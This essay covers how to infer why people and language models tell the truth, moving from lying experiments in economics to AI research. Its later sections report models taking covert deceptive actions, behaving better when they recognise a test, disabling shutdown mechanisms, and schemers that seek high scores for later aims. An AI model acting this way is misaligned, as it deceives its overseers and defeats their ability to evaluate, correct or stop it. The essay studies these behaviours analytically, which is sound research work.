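The size of the reward made little difference. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar changed the average score by 0.005 at most. These results fit poorly with the accountant's formula, which predicts that an accountant who turns down a bonus of 1 in 95% of cases would turn down a bonus of 10 in less than 1%. Perhaps temptation grows more slowly than the reward, or perhaps most people either lie for almost any sum or refuse almost any sum.

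### Eleven explanations for the same reports

Abeler and colleagues then turned other researchers' explanations, which were often informal, into mathematical models. The models fall into three broad groups. In the first, lying bothers the person who does it, regardless of who else knows. In the second, people compare themselves with others, and may mind lying less if they think everyone does it. In the third, people care what an audience will conclude from their report.

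The pooled data ruled out some simple models. If people cared only about money, they would all claim the highest payment. If they cared only about money and seeming honest, they would have no reason to consider what they actually rolled, and the model often predicts that they would all report the same number, which never happened. But eleven models could reproduce all the main patterns, so more ordinary die rolls would not have helped to choose among them.

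The researchers tried to tell the eleven models apart by looking for changes to the experiment for which the models make different predictions. They ran four tests with more than 1,600 students in Nottingham and Oxford.

**The odds of a good draw.** Raising the chance of drawing the higher number made people who drew the lower one more likely to lie. Each person privately drew one of 50 chips marked 4 or 10 and was paid the number they reported, in pounds. Tens made up 10% of the chips for one group and 60% for the other. The researchers chose group sizes of 146 and 328 so that about 131 people in each group should draw a four. In the first group 80 people reported a four, and in the second 43 did. If nobody who drew a ten reported a four, 39% of the people who drew a four lied in the first group and 67% in the second.

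A simple aversion to lying can't explain this, because someone who draws a four and reports a ten tells the same lie for the same £6 in both groups. Wanting to avoid suspicion could explain it. By these figures, more than three quarters of the people who claim a ten are lying when tens are rare, but fewer than a third are when tens are common, so a false claim attracts less suspicion when tens are common. Two other motives also fit the result. Someone who expected £10 may lie to avoid disappointment, and someone who thinks most others will leave with £10 may lie to avoid ending up with less.

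**Beliefs about other people.** The second test changed what people believed about others' reports. Before drawing from the tray with five tens, 340 people imagined two possible results of an earlier session. One group imagined that 20% or 30% of participants had claimed a ten, and the other imagined 70% or 80%. The first group guessed on average that 41% of the real earlier participants had claimed a ten, and the second group guessed 62%. Then 55% of the first group and 49% of the second claimed a ten themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

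All the models in which people compare themselves with others predict more high claims in the second group. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 15 points or more, so it can't rule out a weak effect. But a version of the conformity model that the researchers fitted to realistic numbers predicted a rise of 21 points.

**A draw that the experimenter can see.** In the third test, a computer drew a number from 1 to 10 and recorded it. Participants sat wherever they liked, took as many £1 coins from an envelope as the number they claimed to have drawn, and left without meeting the experimenter, who then counted the remaining coins. The experimenter could find out that the person at a certain desk had lied, but not who had sat there. The 133 people in this group claimed much less than 155 others who drew a chip in private and wrote down a number. If people minded only the lie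 itself, or only how they compared with others, they would have claimed the same amount whether or not anyone could see the draw.

**Lying downwards.** In the fourth test, which used the same recorded draws, nobody reported less than they drew. Several models predict that some people will do this even when the experimenter can see the draw, for instance to avoid looking greedy or getting more than others.

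| Model | Odds | Beliefs | Visible draw | Downward lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of lying | fails | fits | fails | fits |
| Cost of lying, lower if others lie | fails | fails | fails | fits |
| The same, compared only with people who could gain by lying | fails | fails | fails | fits |
| Dislike of inequality | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Dislike of inequality, and cost of lying | fits | fails | fails | fits |
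| Wish not to seem greedy | fails | fits | fails | fails |
| Guilt at disappointing others' expectations | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Love of money, with random mistakes | fails | fits | fails | fails |
| Dislike of disappointment, and cost of lying | fits | fits | fails | fits |
| Wish to seem not to have lied, and cost of lying | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Wish to seem a person who hates lying, and cost of lying | fits | fits | fits | fits |

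A model "fits" a result here even if it would have allowed any result. This is true of the two models not ruled out in the test of beliefs, so their fit there is only weak evidence for them.

All nine of the losing models fail the third test, but that test changed more than who could see the draw. One group wrote a number on a sheet, while the other took coins out of an envelope, which may feel more like stealing. The other three tests on their own still rule out eight of the nine models. The exception is the model that combines a dislike of lying with a dislike of disappointment.

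### How two motives work together

In both surviving models, people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. Abeler and colleagues give a simple version of the first, which closely resembles the accountant's formula:

reward = payment − 3h − θs

As before, h is 1 if the report is false. The variable s is the share of liars among everyone who makes the same report, so it measures how suspicious the report looks. The weight θ is how much a person minds suspicion, and it is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 12. In the accountant's office, colleagues always found out about a lie, but here others can only suspect one, and how suspicious a report looks depends on what everyone else does.

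For a die that pays from 1 to 6, people's choices are consistent with the suspicions about them when about 37% of reported sixes are lies, 15% of reported fives are lies, and all reports of four or less are true. Suppose three people roll a one. If they report a six, each gains 5, loses 3 for lying and loses 0.37θ through suspicion. If they report a five, each gains 4, loses 3 for lying and loses 0.15θ through suspicion.

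- With θ at 2, a six is better than the truth by 1.26 and a five by 0.70, so the first person claims a six.
- With θ at 5, a six is better by 0.15 and a five by 0.25, so the second person claims a five.
- With θ at 8, both lies are worse than the truth, so the third person reports the one.

The second person is the kind who lies but claims less than the maximum. The researchers chose the numbers 3 and 12 to match the die-roll data, so the formula's predictions for the chips are a better check. When most chips are high, it predicts that 16% of people report the low payment, and 13% did. When only a tenth of the chips are high, one consistent outcome of the formula has 68% reporting the low payment, compared with 55% in the experiment. The formula gets the direction of the change right and its size roughly right. But it also predicts that everyone who lies about a visible draw will claim the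 maximum, and about 40% of those liars claimed less.

The researchers acknowledge that their list of models that pass all four tests depends on which models they started with. A twelfth model might also pass. The tests also don't distinguish between sources of the "cost of lying", which could come from moral or religious belief, from wanting to think well of oneself, from a shared view that lying is wrong, or from reluctance to defy whoever is asking. An observer might want to distinguish these, since an accountant who is truthful only because she dislikes defying her boss would behave quite differently if he told her to lie.

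The tests also don't show that each person has both motives. Abeler and colleagues note that their model can also describe a population in which some people care only about lying and others only about reputation. The experiments therefore make it unwise to be nearly certain, before seeing a stranger's choices, that she is motivated by honesty alone or reputation alone, but we can't learn from them which motives the accountant has.

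### Fear of punishment

None of the eleven models includes a fear of punishment. Because the die roll is private, no one can be penalized for lying, yet people still give up most of what they could gain. Fear therefore cannot be the main reason for truthfulness in these experiments, but they don't show how much it matters when there is a fine, as in the accountant's office.

In the same work, the researchers kept participants anonymous because they worried that people whose lies were visible might fear a material penalty, such as exclusion from future experiments. They also ran the visible draw with 69 more people who were not anonymous. Fewer of them lied, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a comparison with only 69 people could easily miss an effect of ten percentage points. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because losing anonymity exposes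 a liar to both punishment and personal disgrace, and fear of either is a reason to tell the truth.

To isolate the effect of fear, an experimenter would have to remove the fine without changing the audience or suggesting that lying has become acceptable. She would also need a second group that faces the fine throughout, because reports can change with practice. In the pooled data, people who reported repeatedly made lower claims.

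Even then, a group average would leave two explanations open. If truth-telling fell from 95% to 75%, a minority might have cared only about the fine, or many might have cared about it somewhat. Telling these apart requires several choices from each person, and the usual experiment records only one.

### Seeming truthful and seeming good

In one of the two models that survived, people want their audience to believe they did not lie on this occasion, while in the other they want to be seen as people who hate lying. Fries (2024) examines this difference in *Signaling motives in lying games*.

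He gives the example of 100 students who tell a professor that they are too sick to sit an exam. Of these, 80 really are sick, 10 are healthy but have an emergency, and 10 are just shirking. A student who worries about seeming to have lied cares that 20% of the messages are false. If all 20 liars had emergencies, this figure would stay the same, but the professor would think better of the average liar, since it takes less dislike of lying to stop someone from shirking than to stop someone with an emergency. A student who wants to seem a good person would therefore find it easier to lie.

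Experiments have confirmed that suspicion affects whether people lie. Fries describes one by Feess and Kerzenmacher, who tossed a virtual coin and let only some of the people with the worse result claim the better one. When more people were able to lie, which made a claim to have won less believable, a smaller proportion of them did.

The wish to seem a good person better explains other results. Researchers in several studies told people how often others had lied. This had no effect on average, because people who had thought lying rarer than it was lied more, and people who had thought it more common lied less. If people cared only about suspicion, learning that lying was common should have discouraged them from lying, because it makes every high claim less believable. But it may also suggest that liars are fairly ordinary people, which makes it less shameful to be one. Le Maux and colleagues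 found that people respond to such information even when others can see exactly who is lying, so suspicion can't be the only motive.

Fries identifies three changes that could separate the two models:

- If low draws become more common, lying falls when people want to seem not to have lied, but it can rise when they want to seem good.
- If some people with an extreme dislike of lying join the group, lying rises in the first case and falls in the second.
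- If the audience already knows more about each person's character, lying rises when people want to seem good, and can go either way when they want to seem not to have lied.

None of these changes requires the experimenter to see anyone's draw. For the accountant, the last change might be a move from a new firm to one where everybody has known her for twenty years. If she tells the truth to build a good reputation, she has less to gain from it there.

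#### Lying to appear honest

A true report can also look like a lie. Suppose a person draws the highest payment, which hardly anyone does, and 70% of the people who claim it are lying. If the payments are 6 and 1, she loses 5 in money by claiming the lower one and, by the formula above, another 3 for lying. But if θ is 15, avoiding suspicion is worth 10.5 to her, so she reports the 1. Shoham Choshen-Hillel and colleagues have found that people lie to appear honest. Abeler and colleagues could not look for such lies among private draws, because the method doesn't reveal who drew what. When the draw was visible, nobody lied downwards, as we would expect if people tell such lies to seem honest, since the lie would be obvious.

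This suggests a good test of the accountant's motives. Suppose her sales were so high that colleagues will assume the true figure is inflated, and will think well of her if she reports a smaller one. The true figure also earns her the bonus, and there is no fine. If she cares about honesty but not her reputation, d is 4 + 1 = 5 and she reports the true figure 99% of the time. If she cares about her reputation but not honesty, d is −4 + 1 = −3 and she reports it 5% of the time.

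### When someone gets hurt

To study how people weigh honesty against kindness, economists often use a two-player game, because a lie about a die roll usually doesn't help or hurt any particular other person. One player, the sender, knows which of two options is better for the other, the receiver, and sends a true or false message about it. The receiver then chooses an option. In the earliest of these experiments, the lies helped the sender and hurt the receiver. *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005) found that people lied mainly when they gained a lot by it or when the receiver lost little.

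The data fit the accountant's formula, in which people weigh the harm against the gain and their dislike of lying. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, showed that the same data also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the result, taking into account the harm to the other player. Suppose 40 people in 100 never lie. When a lie costs the other player $1, 50 of the remaining 60 prefer its result, and when it costs $10, only 30 do. Lying falls from 50% to 30%, although nobody has weighed the harm against the wrongness of lying. Hurkens and Kartik ran similar new experiments and could not reject this account, though this does not confirm it.

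This difference affects what people do when the truth would cause harm. Candidate A's weight on honesty is 4 in the formula, so she will usually lie to save a colleague's job if her weight on harm is 6. Someone who never lies will report the true figure even then. Both turn down the ordinary bonus, but an observer could tell them apart by offering a much larger one.

*Deception: The Role of Guilt* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) offers another explanation for Gneezy's results, in which liars feel guilty about leaving the other person worse off than that person expected. The guilt explanation failed all four tests with the chips and coins. But in those tests an experimenter supplied the money, and people may feel guiltier when their lie costs a stranger money.

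In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2011) studied lies that help the other person. A large fraction of participants were reluctant to lie even when both players would gain from it. In the accountant's terms, both the bonus and kindness favoured the lie, but something outweighed them. Erat and Gneezy take this as evidence of a pure dislike of lying. But some participants were willing to tell a lie that cost them a little and helped the other player a lot. They put a fairly high weight on kindness and a lower one on honesty.

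The evidence that most people avoid lies that help everyone is weaker than that experiment suggests. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, a review with new experiments, reports that most studies from 2011 to 2013 found such reluctance, but that one by Lightle and a later one by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues did not. Two-player games are also harder to interpret than die rolls, as Abeler and colleagues point out. A sender who expects the other player to distrust her might tell the truth to mislead him.

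#### Reputation when the truth hurts

In the harmful-truth case, the accountant's example assumed that her colleagues would approve of a lie that saved a friend's job. Research on moral judgment only partly supports this. *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, by Jensen, Levine and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which Levine asked people to judge lies in various circumstances. When the truth would hurt someone immediately and do no lasting good, 67% thought lying was more moral than telling the truth, but when the hurtful truth also had lasting value, 89% favoured telling it. A true sales figure has lasting value to the firm's investors, even if her friend loses his job over it, so her colleagues might approve of the lie less than the example assumed.

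People may also admire those who tell the truth without considering the consequences. In experiments, Jensen and colleagues compared people who told the truth without finding out how it would affect others with people who looked into the consequences first. Participants judged the first group more ethical and trusted them more. The researchers think this is because people see a harmful lie as much worse than a harmful truth, and someone who never considers lying will never tell a harmful lie. The preference weakened when looking into the consequences was certain not to lead to harmful lies. They also cite work by Huppert and colleagues, who found that observers are more willing to trust someone who says lying is never acceptable than someone who says it sometimes is, even if both of them lie. People seem to know this, because they take stricter positions on honesty in public than in private.

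This undermines the harmful truth as a test. Suppose the weight on harm is 2 and colleagues would think worse of the accountant for lying, even to save a friend, so that r is 1 instead of −1. If she cares about her reputation and the harm, d is now 4 − 2 = 2 and she tells the truth 88% of the time. If she cares about honesty and the harm, d is also 2, so the test can no longer distinguish the two reasons. When r was −1, the probabilities were 88% for honesty and 0.2% for reputation. Before using the test, an observer needs to find out what the accountant thinks her colleagues would admire.

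### What people say instead of lying

In most of these experiments people can only tell the truth or lie. In ordinary conversation they can also be vague, change the subject or choose a gentler true statement, and an observer can learn something about their reasons from which of these they choose. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models such choices. The speaker in the model wants to inform the listener, be kind and look good. Like the accountant's formula, the model treats each goal as a reward feature with a weight, so an observer can infer the goals behind a remark.

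Suppose someone asks what you thought of their poem, and it was terrible. Saying "It was amazing" would be kind but false, while "It was terrible" would be true but unkind. Many people would say "It wasn't amazing", which is true but less informative and less hurtful than "It was terrible". *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* extends earlier work by the same group to indirect remarks like this one. The earlier work had found that people sometimes tell white lies when being informative conflicts with being kind.

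In the experiment, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people scenarios in which the true opinion ranged from no hearts to three. The speaker wanted to be informative, kind, or both, and could choose from eight remarks, made from four adjectives with and without "not". When the true opinion was low, speakers with both goals used "not" more often than those with only one. The model predicted people's choices of words with high accuracy. A speaker may also have a third goal, which is for the listener to see that she is trying to be kind. This helps explain why speakers don't simply choose the kindest or the most informative remark.

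The extra options help an observer in the same way as a new environment. If the accountant could answer "Sales were in line with the season", which is true but hides a bad quarter, she might still get the bonus without saying anything false. Someone who minds only false statements would gladly take this option. Someone who is afraid of being caught misleading people might avoid it as much as a lie. Experiments with private die rolls don't offer such an option, because participants have to report a single number.

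People can also be polite out of custom, much as the accountant might tell the truth out of habit. In ordinary speech, the polite phrase is often both effective and common. The experiment in *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* used an invented language to vary how well an expression worked independently of how common it was. Participants given no special instructions favoured the expression that worked better.

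## Testing why a language model tells the truth

Suppose the company replaces the accountant with a language model that drafts the quarterly report, and a manager asks the model to overstate sales. In tests, the model has given the true figure 95% of the time. Nobody can fine the model, but several explanations still fit its record. It may be honest. It may write whatever its readers will approve of, and the people who read its test answers approved of true figures. It may write whatever scored highly in training, which was also the true figure. Or it may tell the truth only when the situation looks like a test.

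Words like "want" and "think" are shorthand here. "The model wants approval" means that a reward function with a large weight on approval predicts what the model writes. This can be true whether or not anything in the network resembles a human wish.

Let each of these four candidate reasons put a weight of 4 on one feature and 0 on the other three. A feature is 1 when it favours the true figure, −1 when it favours the false one and 0 when it favours neither. The manager's request adds 1 to the reward of the false figure, because developers train models to follow instructions. The noisy choice model then gives these chances of a true figure:

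| Candidate | Ordinary test | Readers prefer the false figure | Training rewards the false figure | Model thinks it is in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Approval | 95% | under 1% | 95% | 95% |
| High score | 95% | 95% | under 1% | 27% |
| Truthful in tests | 95% | 95% | 95% | 27% |

In the last column, the figure for a model that aims for a high score depends on the model treating ordinary use as unscored. If it treated every conversation as possibly part of its training, the figure would stay at 95%. The conditions in the two middle columns are hard to create separately because developers often base the training score on people's approval.

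### Why training on behaviour leaves the motive open

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the network so that whatever produced the high-scoring ones has more influence next time. The score depends on what the model wrote, not on why it wrote it. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines the consequences using a framework called the behavioural selection model. To apply it, one takes a possible motive, predicts how a model with that motive would behave in training, and estimates how much that behaviour would help the motive keep its influence until *deployment*, when the developers put the model to use.

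Several kinds of motive do about equally well by this standard. A *fitness-seeker* wants a high score, deployment, or something closely tied to these. A *schemer* wants something it can get only later, and earns high scores to stay in a position to get it. Mixtures of narrower tendencies, such as copying figures from the ledger and admitting uncertainty, can together earn high scores on training tasks too. The accountant who told the truth out of habit was a simple example of such a mixture.

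An honest model scores as well as a model that gives whatever answer will score highest only if the scorers always prefer the truth. If they prefer a flattering falsehood in 5 cases out of 100, the honest model gets the better score in 95 cases and the other model gets it in all 100. Training would then push slightly away from honesty.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that might expose some fitness-seekers. The developers truthfully offer the model control over its own training inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only a high score now should accept, even if it expects the developers to scrap it afterwards. A model that wants to reach deployment should decline, as should a schemer or an honest model. Suppose these four kinds of model are equally likely, and that the score-seeking model declines 5% of the time while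 each of the others declines 95% of the time. If the model declines, the probability that it is honest rises from 25% to 33%. If it accepts, the probability that it wants only a high score now rises from 25% to 86%.

The model must also believe the offer, which it may have little reason to do. If developers respond to a bad result by training the model until it passes, the model may stop believing such offers, or it may have a motive that the test doesn't reveal.

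#### Objections to the framework

The framework could mislead readers into thinking all of these motives are equally likely. Before any scoring starts, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and later training may mostly strengthen dispositions it already has. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It tracked two models through further training on people's and other models' preferences. The choice of starting model appeared to affect the final balance between informing and pleasing more than the choice of preference data or training method did.

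Training also stops long before behaviour is perfect, and it can't reward a lie the model never tries. An honest motive that loses 5 points in 100 might therefore survive. Some motives may also be harder for a network to keep. Redwood Research points out that a schemer needs to reason about when a high score serves its real aim. If the model never needs that reasoning during training, it may lose it and become an ordinary fitness-seeker.

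Developers can also train on more than behaviour, for example by having a model study written principles and reason from them before it acts. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions openly permit an unwanted shortcut, so a model that takes it is not disobeying. Redwood Research accepts that this can let a model with well-meaning motives score close to the maximum, and thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. It also thinks real models are unlikely to fit any of these types neatly.

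These considerations affect how likely each motive is before testing, and they may matter a lot. But people who disagree about the model's motive, like the cynic and the trusting observer of the accountant, cannot settle the disagreement with tests in which every motive predicts the same behaviour.

### Inferring a reward from a model's outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning applies quite directly to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a series of choices. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the result is that text plus the token. The observer knows these dynamics exactly, so only the reward is unknown. Anyone who can run the model can also see the probability of every next token, so limited data is much less of a problem than it was with the accountant.

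Adding a token always has the same effect, so potential shaping does no harm as long as the model only writes. Once it can send the report or look things up in the ledger, the results of its actions may change, so an observer again needs to know whether the model values the act or its results.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward they already knew. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs well above toxic outputs from before this training. The inferred rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

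As a further check, they trained fresh copies of the models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic continuation on a standard set of prompts was 12.4% before training, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. Training on the original reward hardly changed the larger model's results, so the similar figure for the inferred reward is little evidence that the two rewards are alike.

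Each of the 60 rounds of fitting produced a slightly different reward function. Eight of these functions classified sentences about equally well but differed in the size of their rewards. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave clean sentences large rewards. A function that scores a toxic sentence −10 and a clean one 0 would rank them the same way as a function that scores them 0 and 10. But if an empty reply scored 0 under both, it would tie with the clean sentence under the first function and with the toxic sentence under the second.

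Joselowitz and colleagues call this ambiguity a strength, because the different rewards can reflect the variety of human preferences and a developer can choose among them. That is reasonable if the goal is to find a reward to train with, but the ambiguity is a weakness if the goal is to learn what this model was trained on, since it had one training reward and at most one of the eight can match it. The researchers also chose the examples by toxicity, so the method could measure how a reward separates toxic text from clean text but could hardly have revealed that the model had been trained for something else.

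#### Learning from the cases a reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity. They collected 20,000 pairs of outputs for each family of models. Each pair has one output from before training against toxicity and one from after. Their method looks for pairs that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a larger gap between the two scores in those pairs. They prove that this shrinks the set of reward functions that fit, although more than one remains.

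A smaller set of possible rewards is an improvement only if it still contains the true one. Some pairs really are nearly equal. If an accountant's true d in some case is 1 and an observer insists that it must be at least 2, the observer rules out some explanations, including the correct one. The requirement for a larger gap comes from the method and adds no evidence about the model.

The results support this. For each reward function, the table shows how well it classified outputs and how far it was from the true reward, after adjusting for differences in scale. F1 is a classification score, and the best possible value is 1.

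| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Widest gap | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Widest gap, failures found with the true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with the true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Widest gap, failures found from the fit alone | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from the fit alone | 0.802 | 0.822 |

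The two methods in the last rows classify best and are furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that finding failures from the fit alone gave the most faithful reward, but their figures show the opposite. The versions that came closer to the true reward than the standard methods needed the true labels, which nobody has when trying to infer an unfamiliar model's reward.

The inferred rewards were still useful. Training on a failure-aware reward cut toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true reward. The researchers acknowledge that their data cover only toxicity and may miss other preferences the model learned.

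#### Weights for informing and pleasing

Murthy and colleagues used the model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had fitted to people. It has weights for three goals that people might recognise: being informative, being kind, and appearing to have a certain balance of the two. Murthy's team gave language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same kind of story, in which someone asks what you thought of their cake and your true opinion is between one and five stars. For each story, the language model picked one of eight remarks, and the researchers worked out which weights best explained its picks.

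One fitted number, from 0 to 1, describes how much the speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind. It was about 0.2 higher in models that reasoned before answering than in those that didn't. Instructions also had a strong effect. Asking for informative feedback raised the weight on informing, and asking the model to make someone feel good moved the weights towards a pattern that the researchers associate with sycophancy. People given similar goals shifted in similar directions, but less.

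So the weights describe a model together with its instructions. An employer who learns that a model puts a high weight on informing still knows little about what it will do once a manager tells it to keep investors happy. The researchers also usually asked what a character in the story would say, and a model might answer by predicting what people say. They repeated the task with the language model itself as the speaker and averaged over the versions, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

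The inferred weights had an average squared error of 0.03 on data held back from the fitting, compared with 0.06 for weights picked at random. The weights therefore capture something regular in the choices, but a different list of goals might predict the same remarks, so the result doesn't show that kindness and informativeness are the right features. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that human goals may not be the ones that best describe language models.

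### When a model thinks it is being tested

Changing one circumstance to see whether the behaviour changes may be more informative. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 settings that other researchers had built independently.

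The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested. OpenAI compares the danger to that of punishing someone for cheating, which may make them honest or just more careful not to get caught. Ordinary training to improve the models' abilities also made them recognise tests more often.

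Both explanations can fit o3's figures under the accountant's formula. Suppose the pull towards a covert action is 1. If o3 is honest, its weight on honesty must have risen from 2.9 to 6.5. If it puts weight only on behaving well in tests, and that weight is 8, its estimate of the chance that it is being tested must have risen from 36% to 81%. In ordinary use, where it might estimate that chance at 10%, the honest model would still act covertly 0.4% of the time, while the model that values only test behaviour would do so 55% of the time. These weights are invented, and o3's real figures average over many different settings, but no further result from the same tests could distinguish the two explanations.

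The researchers therefore changed the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they added such reasoning. Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that recognising a test affects how the models behave. OpenAI concludes that awareness of testing explains at least part of the low rates, and expects more covert actions in realistic situations that don't look like tests.

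It is less clear why awareness of being tested matters. A model might behave well in order to pass, or thinking about a test might lead it to consider rules that it follows whenever it considers them. Adding a reminder of the rules that doesn't mention a test could help separate these explanations. If the reminder reduces covert actions as much as thinking about a test does, the first explanation is less likely.

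A different set of tests used conversations that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed some code when it hadn't. In these tests, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two sets of tests measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. It says it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but suggests that the model's awareness of being tested may be one factor.

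### When a clearer instruction changes the behaviour

Shutdown experiments show how a change of wording can help separate two motives. Palisade Research gave models a task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown. They may have been trying to keep running, or they may have been trying to finish the task because they thought finishing took priority.

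Palisade Research tested whether unclear instructions explained the resistance by telling the models that they must allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and in one version that this took priority over every other instruction. Resistance became less common, so confusion about priorities probably explained some of it. But OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown, so unclear instructions weren't the whole explanation.

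The remaining cases could come from a drive to finish tasks rather than a wish to survive, since training that rewards finished tasks could make that drive outweigh even a clear instruction. Asking the model to shut down after it has finished would better separate the two explanations. Resistance at that point would suggest a wish to keep running, because a drive to finish would no longer give the model a reason to resist.

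A model that obeys a shutdown instruction may still want to stay switched on. Suppose staying on is worth 2 to the model, finishing its task is worth 1 and following a clear instruction is worth 6. Allowing the shutdown is then worth 6 and resisting it is worth 3, so d is 3 in favour of allowing it, and the model complies 95% of the time.

The wording and placement of an instruction can also matter in ways that neither motive explains. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resistance varied widely between models and was affected by how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. To the researchers' surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's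 request, than when it was in the user's message. An observer who tested only the system prompt would therefore have concluded that the models resist more strongly than one who tested only the user's message.

The company could use the same method on its model. If the model overstates sales at the manager's request, the company could tell it that accurate figures take priority over anything a manager asks. If it then gives the true figure, it probably lied earlier out of obedience. But it may now be telling the truth out of obedience too, so the test helps explain the lie but doesn't show that the model is honest.

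### When the truth would hurt someone

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 language models 3,000 dilemmas in which good aims conflict. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking some of its results. Exposing it would halt trials of treatments that are helping dying patients, and the model has to say whether it would hide the deception.

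Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas and listed the values behind each option, sorted into 16 classes such as truthfulness, care and privacy. People rated how well the listed values supported the actions in 150 of the dilemmas, giving an average score of 4.25 out of 5. Each time a model chose an option, the researchers counted a win for that option's values over the values behind the other option. They then used these wins to rate the values, as chess federations rate players.

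All the leading models ranked privacy first or second, but they ranked care differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 put it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put it tenth and eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique reads a student's essay that contains a coded plea for help about their home. Gemini and DeepSeek reported their concern, but GPT-4.1 and Claude didn't.

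Chess ratings of a model's values can't be read as weights, even though they use a logistic formula like the accountant's. A chess player wins alone, but in these dilemmas several values may support the chosen option, and each gets credit for the win. If professionalism supported the truthful option in every dilemma, truthfulness and professionalism would get much the same rating even if the model cared about only one of them, and more dilemmas of the same kind would not show which one.

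The stakes cause a similar problem. Across ten models, truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher on average when it concerned another AI than when it concerned a person. The models may give more weight to honesty towards machines, or they may give it the same weight in both cases but the truth may do more harm in the dilemmas about people. Changing only the number of patients at risk in a dilemma, or only whether the deceived party is a person, would help separate these explanations. The first change would show how much the model's honesty depends on the harm, which the accountant's past refusals could not show.

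The models' answers may also not be real choices, because the questions were about what they would do in a story, and a model that recognises a test might answer differently from how it would act. Chiu and colleagues report that the ratings help predict how models respond to harmful requests in HarmBench, a separate test. This is some evidence that the ratings apply beyond the stories, although models might recognise HarmBench as a test too.

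### Asking the model and looking inside it

Chiu and colleagues also asked two models directly which of two values they prioritize. The resulting rankings correlated slightly negatively with the rankings from the dilemmas (−0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Privacy ranked fourteenth in both models' direct answers and first in their choices. The direct answers were also less consistent across wordings than the choices were across settings. A model's general account of its values is therefore weak evidence of what it will choose, even within the same study.

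A chain of thought is more useful because it is about a particular decision and is written before the model makes it. The researchers from OpenAI and Apollo could not have run their experiment without one. It can also reveal a feature nobody had thought to test. If the company's model writes that the manager seems to be checking its honesty, an observer learns that the model has noticed a possible test, which the observer could not have learned from the true figure alone.

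However, the model also writes its chain of thought, and the same rewards may shape it. If training penalises reasoning that mentions approval or scores, a model that aims for a high score has as much incentive to write about honesty as an honest model does. OpenAI says that reading the reasoning works only if developers don't train the model to make its reasoning look good, and urges them to keep that reasoning readable. It says the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning nobody can read.

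OpenAI's remedy for covert actions makes this harder to apply. The training taught o3 and o4-mini to quote principles against deception as they reasoned. OpenAI hopes this leads them to behave well for the right reasons, and the good results in unfamiliar settings are encouraging. But after such training, we would expect a model to appeal to honesty in its chain of thought whether it accepts the principles or has only learned to recite them. Such an appeal is therefore weaker evidence that the model accepts the principles than it would have been before the training.

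Researchers can also examine the activity inside the network, which a model may be less able to adjust for its readers than its words. They might find a pattern that appears whenever the company's model gives a true figure. If telling the truth also won approval and a high score in every example, the pattern could represent any of the three. Joselowitz and colleagues built their inferred rewards on a model's internal representations of text, and many different rewards still fitted.

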